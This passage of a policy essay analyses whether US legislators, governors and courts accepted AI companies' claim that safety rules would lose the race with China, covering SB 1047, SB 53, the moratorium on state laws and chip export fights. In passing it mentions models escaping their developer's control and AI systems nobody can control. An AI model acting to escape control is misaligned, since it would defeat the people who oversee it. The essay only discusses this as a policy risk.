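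In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates of the effect made by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
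| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

On these estimates, six weeks without pretraining gives the world two or three extra days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and all such forecasts are very uncertain. But even a delay several times as long would support what Favaro and Clark wrote in June about a company pausing alone.

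The estimate measures only time. It leaves out any gains in security and alignment, which were Anthropic's stated reasons, and any influence on others. Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. A pause may be worth more than the days it adds if it can change what a rival is willing to do.

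The six-week delay also fits Amodei's earlier account better than his critics might expect. The six months of safety work he described to ChinaTalk would have used up a quarter of a two-year lead, and six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to 12 months. The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic, though, because its delay uses up none of America's lead as long as OpenAI and Google keep going. The company risked its place among American developers, so the delay doesn't test whether China would overtake an America that slowed down.

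Readers of StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether Anthropic's announced pause was sincere. One asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using the time for later stages of training, as it normally would. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public announcement would be egregious, and that someone inside the company would expose it. A third noted that the delay would end around the time the new Congress was seated. A more sympathetic reader argued that Anthropic's position had been consistent, since a company can want every developer to slow down and still refuse to stop alone. The same reader thought the Chinese developers' recent difficulties meant Anthropic had less to lose by being cautious.

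The timing doesn't establish the motive. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before the announcement, according to Lotz, so the news came too late to help sell them or for investors to consider before buying.

Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) thinks Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety, and that it encourages others to run both races. Amodei admits there is a tension, because a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei now answers the objection about China himself, saying America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. An executive who has said this and delayed a training run by six weeks will find it harder to tell a committee that a six-week safety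 test would lose the race.

Few in Washington seemed ready to accept the offer. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on December 1 that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

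## Legislative decisions in which the claim was accepted or refused

Votes and vetoes reveal more than remarks at a hearing, because legislators can distrust an executive and still decline to regulate the industry, or agree that America must beat China and regulate it anyway. Skeptical remarks also do a company little harm unless a law follows. Officials often publish their reasons for a vote or veto, which helps because they may give companies what they want without accepting their account. A decision counts as clear acceptance of the race claim only if the companies got what they wanted and the official cited the race as a reason.

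### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to be able to switch those models off and to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

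Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, paid for a website called Stop SB 1047. Transformer reports that the site urged Californians to tell their Assembly members that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California, and argued that the federal government should handle a matter affecting national security and American competitiveness. Anthropic, which had won amendments to the bill, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

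The race claim did not persuade the California Assembly, which passed SB 1047 on August 28 by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, as the campaign against it had wanted, but he did not give the race claim as his reason.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, the only race Newsom (2024) mentions is the one to regulate "a technology still in its infancy", and he never mentions China or any other rival. His main objection is that the bill selects models by size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he writes, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objects that it does not take into account whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, and that it applies strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

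Some of Newsom's reasoning conflicts with the race claim. He was also concerned about smaller models, which a company afraid of losing to China would be unlikely to want. He rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI had argued nearly the opposite.

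The governor came closest to the companies' position when he warned against curtailing innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have endangered California's place as "the global hub of innovation". This argument resembles the race claim, but the rival is any place the companies might move to. A governor has more reason to worry about companies leaving than about China, because the state would lose their taxes and jobs.

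Newsom may have accepted the argument about China privately and left it out of his message, since officials publicly give only the reasons they are willing to defend. The message shows only that the companies could win without the governor endorsing their claim.

### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to block state AI laws. In May the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of President Trump's budget bill, which passed by one vote. That vote is poor evidence that members accepted a race claim. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it and would have opposed it.

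Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee turned the ban into a condition on federal money. According to Insurance Journal (2025), states that regulated AI would only have been barred from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure under the Senate version. Cruz had raised the idea at his May hearing on the race with China, two months after Christopher Lehane of OpenAI had asked the White House for similar relief.

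Republican senators could not easily ignore the moratorium's opponents. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the Senate's text would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's safety online. Tennessee had also passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

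Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who had argued at the May hearing that standards could speed up AI, said the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers". In IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, she calls the moratorium "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes Blackburn citing her years of work with legislators and parents.

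The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to adopt the amendment removing the AI moratorium. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 state AI laws would stay in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending.

Fewer senators had rejected the race claim than the margin suggests. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, though he had not changed his mind about the race. On the Senate floor he named China among those who disliked the moratorium. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little to gain from voting for a provision that was certain to lose.

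The senators who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws did not deny that there was a race. Cantwell accepted that U.S. leadership in AI mattered but denied that it required the moratorium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she says Congress can't "just run over good state consumer protection laws" and gives robocalls and deepfakes as examples of what states can fight. She adds that the vote lets senators work on a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI.

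Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that anyone can get a proposal done by attaching the word China to it. The moratorium is a counterexample, because its backers invoked China and still lost to opponents who talked about children.

### Two state laws and a presidential order

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. After the veto, he had asked a group of experts to study the question, and Wiener drew on their report. The new law relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. It does not require companies to be able to shut models down, and it drops the earlier bill's approach to liability for harm.

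Lehane had written to Newsom that August, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had joined federal or European safety arrangements. He invoked the space race to argue against differing state rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which made it harder to argue that no leading developer could accept it. When Newsom signed it, he said California had shown that it could protect its communities while its AI industry kept growing. He again treated leadership as something the state had and wanted to keep, and he did not mention China.

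SB 1047 and SB 53 are the most useful of these cases to compare because they had the same author, addressed the same catastrophic harms and went to the same governor. They differed mainly in how much they required. By the time Newsom considered SB 53, he also had his experts' report and Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, and the federal government had moved further from regulating AI. But if Newsom had believed that any state safety law would lose the race, he should have vetoed both bills.

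Late in 2025, Republican leaders in the House tried again to override state laws, this time by attaching a provision to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December. On December 11, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on a national policy for AI.

Trump made the race claim in the order itself, writing that the country was in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of these laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, which revived the financial pressure that the Senate had removed in July. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules but told them not to override state child-safety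 laws, which suggests that the White House had learned from Blackburn's revolt.

Trump's executive order gave companies an ally in court and a threat to use against state legislators, but SB 53 remained law because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. It is also hard to tell whom the companies had persuaded, since Trump had made American dominance in AI official policy in January, before Lehane quoted that policy to him.

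The RAISE Act was awaiting New York Governor Kathy Hochul's signature when Trump signed the order. Alex Bores, a Democrat then running for Congress, sponsored the bill in the Assembly. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Hochul signed the bill about a week after Trump's order, on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing such models and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

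In her announcement, Hochul presented the law as a standard shared with California and said the federal government was lagging behind. So she refused the exemption Trump wanted for the companies, but she removed the part of the bill most like the approval process Altman had called disastrous. If the race claim had any effect on the New York law, it was probably this removal.

### Federal bills in 2026

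Members of Congress began using America's lead as a reason to regulate. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

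Obernolte and his colleagues took the rules for frontier developers out of the draft and introduced them separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Obernolte says it will protect Americans from catastrophic risk and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Lehane had used the same goal of U.S. leadership to argue for voluntary cooperation.

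Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. That same week, leading chief executives were calling for slower development, but legislators had no agreed response, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. House Speaker Mike Johnson played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

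Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft bill that Anthropic circulated and Politico published on October 16. The bill would have let the government block a model's release only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

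SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for and disclose. In Anthropic's draft, they limit when the government may intervene, and the word "imminent" makes the test even harder to meet. A model might give would-be terrorists a great deal of help even if no one could show that an attack was close. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law.

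Anthropic told Politico that its leaked AI safety bill contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June, and did not cite competitors to defend the bill's limits. After the backlash, it promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company can thus ask for light rules without making a race claim, perhaps because its audience already knows the claim.

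In September, Vermont independent Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed far stricter rules. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, then require federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

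Sanders had already faced the race claim that spring, when he discussed international cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists at the Capitol. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said that China was spreading propaganda against American data centers and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into it". According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Both attacked Sanders as someone helping the rival, but neither said how much any particular rule would slow America down.

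Congress had not regulated advanced AI when Democrats won control of it in November. Not voting on a bill leaves companies as free as voting it down, but members can have many motives for delay. Members disagreed about whether to override state laws, which committee should lead and whether developers needed supervision at all.

### A court as the audience

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's ban on unlawful and unfair business practices. It challenges practices that include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

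The plaintiffs use the companies' warnings as admissions, adding, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that in the meantime there would be great companies. They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly. They also cite a filing for Anthropic's share listing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic wrote that warning for investors, who are legally entitled to hear about risks, and the plaintiffs were using it in court within days.

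The plaintiffs also answer one version of the race claim, "it will be built anyway", before any company has made it in the case. They write that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". This objection would hold even if the prediction were correct. In Scott and Lyman's terms, the plaintiffs call the account illegitimate.

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit and the other defendants did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no defendant had filed a response with the court.

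A judge would assess a race claim differently than a senator would. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, and when California courts decide whether a nuisance is unreasonable, they can weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. A company could argue that keeping America ahead of China has social value. It might then have to support that argument with evidence, and the plaintiffs could test the evidence by demanding documents and questioning executives under oath.

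A judge may never rule on the companies' claim about China. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, which may be their way of showing that they have suffered enough harm to sue. A judge who found that insufficient, or who thought the matter belonged to legislators, could dismiss the case, and the companies would win without anyone having honored their account.

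OpenAI's response to a similar request in Florida suggests another defense. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. OpenAI did not cite China in its public reply. It said that it had paused training its most capable models until further safeguards were ready, and that it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". The call for industry-wide policies is a milder version of the claim that "we cannot stop alone", although OpenAI had just paused that training alone. The judge had not ruled by mid-November.

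Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a complaint that accuses the four companies of breaking the law by agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint was filed within about a week of Amodei's September essay. If such a suit succeeded, "we cannot stop alone" would become a stronger excuse, because the companies could not lawfully stop together either unless the government allowed or ordered it.

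### What separates acceptance from refusal

| Decision | Who made the race claim, and to whom | Result | Did the decision-maker cite the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 in the California Assembly, August 2024 | A campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz, to voters and members | Passed, 41 to 9 | The vote itself gives no reasons |
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | The same campaign to the public; OpenAI raised competitiveness with the bill's author | Vetoed | No. Newsom cited flaws in the bill and the risk to innovation |
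| Moratorium on state laws, July 2025 | Cruz to the Senate, after similar requests from companies | Removed, 99 to 1 | Opponents cited children and consumers; Cantwell also cited American leadership |
| SB 53, September 2025 | OpenAI, to Newsom | Signed | No. Newsom said that safety and growth were compatible |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Trump, to the states and the public | Federal pressure on state laws | Yes |
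| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Trump in his order, and an industry political fund | Signed after Hochul weakened it | No. Hochul cited federal inaction |
| Federal bills, 2026 | Officials and industry groups, to Congress and the public | None passed | Obernolte cited leadership in favor of his bill |
| Nonprofits' suit, November 2026 | Nobody in court by November 13 | Undecided | Not yet applicable |

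Trump is the only decision-maker in the table who plainly accepted the race claim as a reason to hold back rules for developers. Newsom's veto gave the companies the result they wanted, but he did not base it on the race claim. Most of the other decisions went at least partly against the companies.

How much the proposed rule demanded and how broad an exemption was sought fit the outcomes best. Governors signed laws that mainly required disclosure, and they rejected or removed stronger controls. The Senate refused an exemption that would have covered nearly every state AI law without putting a federal rule in their place. Having a milder rule available made it easier for governors to agree, but the milder, five-year version of the moratorium also failed.

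The gravity of the harm explains these decisions less well than Scott and Lyman's theory would suggest. SB 1047 and SB 53 both concerned catastrophe, but SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed. The moratorium failed mainly over smaller but already familiar harms, such as deepfakes and dangers to children online. Parents can describe these harms to senators, whereas a future catastrophe has no victims yet who could lobby. Executives at the May 2025 hearing avoided the race claim when senators asked about children, and the vote two months later suggests they were right to expect that it wouldn't persuade them.

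In the Senate, it seems to have mattered a great deal who else objected. Seventeen Republican governors did, which gave Republican senators a respectable reason to oppose their own party's bill. But when the alliance of states, parents and consumer groups had less at stake, as with audits for the largest developers, nobody forced the House to vote. Party explains these decisions less well. Democratic governors signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a Republican president attacked such laws. But a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after eight California Democrats in Congress had urged him to, and nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium.

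### Belief, money and states' rights

Trump may have decided according to what he already believed about China, in which case the companies' claims added nothing. Existing beliefs can't explain the Senate's vote, because no senator at the May 2025 hearing had denied that America should stay ahead, and the moratorium still lost. Belief in the race may be necessary for the claim to work, but senators who held it could still doubt that a particular exemption would help.

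Election spending is easier to test because its timing is known. The largest fund is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched it in August 2025. Transformer reports that it raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also launched two super PACs, including one for California.

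Leading the Future did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when the Senate voted on the moratorium, so fear of its money can't explain either decision. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law after its launch. In November 2025 it made Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, its first target and said that laws like his would help China win. Hochul signed the bill the following month. If the fund was meant to frighten governors into vetoes, it failed in California and New York. It may still have helped companies get a weaker law in New York, though older forms of influence, such as campaign donations and private lobbying, were also present throughout. Nobody outside the New York negotiations can say how much of the rewriting Hochul would have demanded without that pressure.

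Federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, explains the Senate vote on the moratorium well. State officials were defending their own authority, and some might have objected to a federal ban on state laws on any subject. The vote therefore can't be read simply as a refusal of the race claim, since a senator could have believed the claim about China and still voted to protect the states. Federalism also helps explain why House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act. It doesn't explain the veto of SB 1047, because the governor insisted on his state's right to regulate but declined to use it.

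There are too few cases to tell which of these explanations is right. Six features that a case either has or lacks can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only eight rows. Two of those rows are about the same bill, and one is still undecided. The cases also influenced one another. Newsom decided two of them, Hochul copied his second decision, and Trump acted after Congress failed to. Adding or removing a single row could change the apparent pattern.

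The selection also favors famous fights, where the race claim may do worst because they attract organized opponents. The claim could be more effective with a committee chair who quietly decides not to schedule a bill, but such a decision leaves no vote or veto message to study. A fairer comparison would cover every state and federal bill on advanced AI introduced since 2023, noting which ones drew a race claim and how far each got.

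## How acceptance shapes later policy and rivals' conduct

An official who accepts a race claim can repeat it, and others can then build on it without asking for evidence. A rival government may also hear the claim and compete harder, which would make it truer. American documents record the early steps of this process well, but there is much less evidence that American talk has changed China's behavior.

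### From argument to common knowledge

In March 2021, when the race claim still needed defending in Washington, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved its final report. Congress had set up the commission to advise on AI and defense. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon (Axios, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*, 2021), so people from the industry helped write the official version of the claim.

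NSCAI's commissioners did not assume that their readers already agreed with them. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called their message "uncomfortable" and said they had "a duty to convince" the government's leaders. In the *Final Report Executive Summary*, the commissioners argued that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends continued, but warned that the contest was "not like the space race to the moon". In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they admitted that most indexes still put America ahead, and added that China's progress would not worry them if a single authoritarian party did not run the country.

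The commissioners mostly wanted the government to do more. They proposed doubling civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and creating a council under the vice president to direct technology strategy. They also wanted more testing of the government's own AI systems and a regular high-level dialogue with China. They thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research". They used the race to justify public spending and diplomacy, but not to attack safety rules.

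By July 2025 the government was stating the race as fact and no longer arguing for it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its introduction offers no evidence that a rival is trying to win or would succeed, and never names China. The only source it cites for the race is an executive order President Trump signed that January. The plan's three signatories also write that America must win "just like we won the space race", the comparison that the commission had rejected. Their first recommendations come under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation".

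Meanwhile, companies had repeated the president's words back to the White House. Christopher Lehane of OpenAI quoted the January order in his submission on the plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) found that Google had welcomed the order's goal of dominance and that Anthropic had endorsed the effort to strengthen it. The day after the plan came out, the White House published praise from the technology industry in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), which begins with a compliment to Trump from Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies and the government could now cite each other as authorities for the race. By September 2026 Trump had shortened the claim to the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

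In Scott and Lyman's terms, the race had become a background expectancy, something a speaker can rely on without defending it. The documents are strong evidence of this change, though some of the difference between them comes from their purposes, since advisers write to persuade a government and the White House writes a plan to tell agencies what to do.

The commission's own contribution is harder to measure. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* reported in 2021 that senior policymakers of both parties already believed in a long struggle with China, and that the commission's report reinforced their view. The commission could also influence policy more directly. It supplied draft legislation and executive orders with its recommendations. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the October 2022 chip controls partly to commissioner Jason Matheny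 and to Tarun Chhabra, who then worked in the White House and later testified for Anthropic.

### One premise, opposite chip policies

People who agree that America must win the race can still disagree completely about how to win it. Chip exports are the clearest case. Anthropic says America must withhold its best chips from China to win, while Nvidia says America must sell them there.

In his December 2025 testimony, Chhabra described three contests: building the best models, spreading American technology abroad, and putting AI to use at home. He supported the administration's efforts to export the American "stack" of chips, data centers, models and applications. But he opposed extending this to China, saying, "America should not power China's AI stack". He expected China to fill its gaps with American chips while it learned to make its own, and then to undercut American companies around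 the world, as he said it had done with 5G networks. He dismissed the hope that China would become addicted to American chips, because he thought the Communist Party wants China to be self-sufficient and other countries to depend on it.

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, started from the same premise. "In order to win the race, you need to have the biggest ecosystem," he told reporters when the Action Plan came out, according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and 'ideological bias'* (2025). Transformer reports that he preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to giving China a reason to build its own. Nvidia, which would sell the chips, called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

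The two sides disagree partly about what the race is for and partly about how China would behave. If Chinese companies would buy American chips and neglect their own, sales would preserve American influence over them. If China would build its own chip industry anyway, sales would only help it train better models in the meantime. FDD (2026) takes the second view, arguing that China is using American chips to gain time. Sacks himself supplied some evidence against the first. In December 2025 he said that China was "rejecting" the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, according to an earlier headline cited in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, and a government that turns away imports to protect its own manufacturers is not growing dependent on those imports.

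The text of the Action Plan was closer to Anthropic's position. In it, the White House promised to export American AI to every country willing to join an American alliance, and said that denying computing power to adversaries was a matter of national security. Chhabra asked senators on December 2, 2025 to resist sales of chips like the H200, but six days later Trump announced that he would allow them.

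The Commerce Department carried out that decision in January. Under the new policy, an exporter must show that the sale will not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). None of these conditions requires the exporter to show that the sale will preserve the American lead. Officials were still supposed to weigh the security risks of each deal (Mayer Brown, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, defended the sales in much the same terms as Sacks, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

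| Date | Decision | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Tighter |
| 2025 | The Trump administration suspends a Biden rule on chip exports, which lets Chinese firms buy some high-end components without a license for over a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to consider H200 sales case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them | Looser |
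| July 2026 | Lawmakers move to put three chip measures into the annual defense bill | Tighter, if the bill passes |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers | Tighter |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to attach three chip bills to the defense bill | Tighter, if the bill passes |

A scandal did more than either argument to move Congress in late 2026. Lawmakers had been trying to add chip measures to the defense bill since July, when Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In November, allegations emerged about Huang's ties to a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson then said a consensus for limits was growing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain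 traction* (2026). Huang resigned but returned after Trump vouched for him. Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that federal investigators were examining whether anyone had illegally rerouted chips. The president might have to bargain, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

On December 3, the day Huang testified to the Banking Committee, its chair, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the main bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. H200 sales would remain possible case by case, so the bill would give neither Anthropic nor Nvidia everything it wanted. Congress had not yet voted on the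 package.

The evidence for this step is strong because both sides put their reasoning on record. Each company took the side that suited its business. Each could use the shared belief in the race to present its own interest as the country's, but officials could not use that belief to choose between them.

### Who has to prove what

Once officials accept that losing the race would be a disaster, they may expect anyone who proposes a safety rule to show that it won't end America's lead, rather than expecting companies that oppose the rule to show that it will.

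When nobody knows how much delay a rule would cause, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a proposed test might delay a developer by between two days and three months. If the regulator has to prove that the developer's lead over its rivals is safe, the test is rejected because the delay could be three months, but if the developer has to prove that its lead is in danger, its objection fails because the delay could be only two days.

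Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. On this view, a country should win first and deal with the dangers afterwards. Abiri argues that officials who treat AI leadership as a matter of national survival turn ordinary policy choices into tests of patriotism. The United States then becomes reluctant to restrict its own companies unless its rivals accept similar limits.

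The sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and Abiri disputes them all. The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. This reply is weaker than it looks, because it shows only how quickly others can match a particular model. A short lead can last if the leader keeps releasing better models, as American companies have done. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023.

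The second assumption is that safety rules slow companies down substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation. That research generally finds small effects on competitiveness, which is encouraging but may not carry over to AI. The estimates that current safety bills would cause a few days' delay are more direct evidence.

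The third assumption is that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe, because it would spread tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, tools for biological weapons later, and eventually lead to AI systems that nobody can control. This is the most important of the three replies, since even a lead that lasted and required no sacrifice would not be worth having if the leader's own products caused a catastrophe.

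The Action Plan contains some evidence that the burden has shifted to a rule's defenders, who must now justify keeping it. The White House told agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", and to review past consumer-protection orders that might burden innovation. But the White House also used the race to argue for testing. It wanted a federal center to check advanced models for national security risks, reasoning that adversaries' models will probably soon be able to do whatever American models can do now. It wanted the center to work with developers on these tests, and did not propose letting the government block a release.

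#### Accepting a threat and accepting the remedy

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde present a theory of what happens when an audience accepts a claim about danger. A speaker makes a "securitizing move" by calling something a threat to a group's survival and asking for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The move "securitizes" the issue only if the relevant audience accepts it.

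Accepting a securitizing move resembles honoring an account, since in both theories the audience decides whether the speaker's words succeed, and the danger need not be real. But in Scott and Lyman's theory, an honored account ends the questioning and lets a relationship carry on as before, while an audience that accepts a securitizing move permits the speaker to do something new, such as spending without the usual scrutiny or overriding the usual rules.

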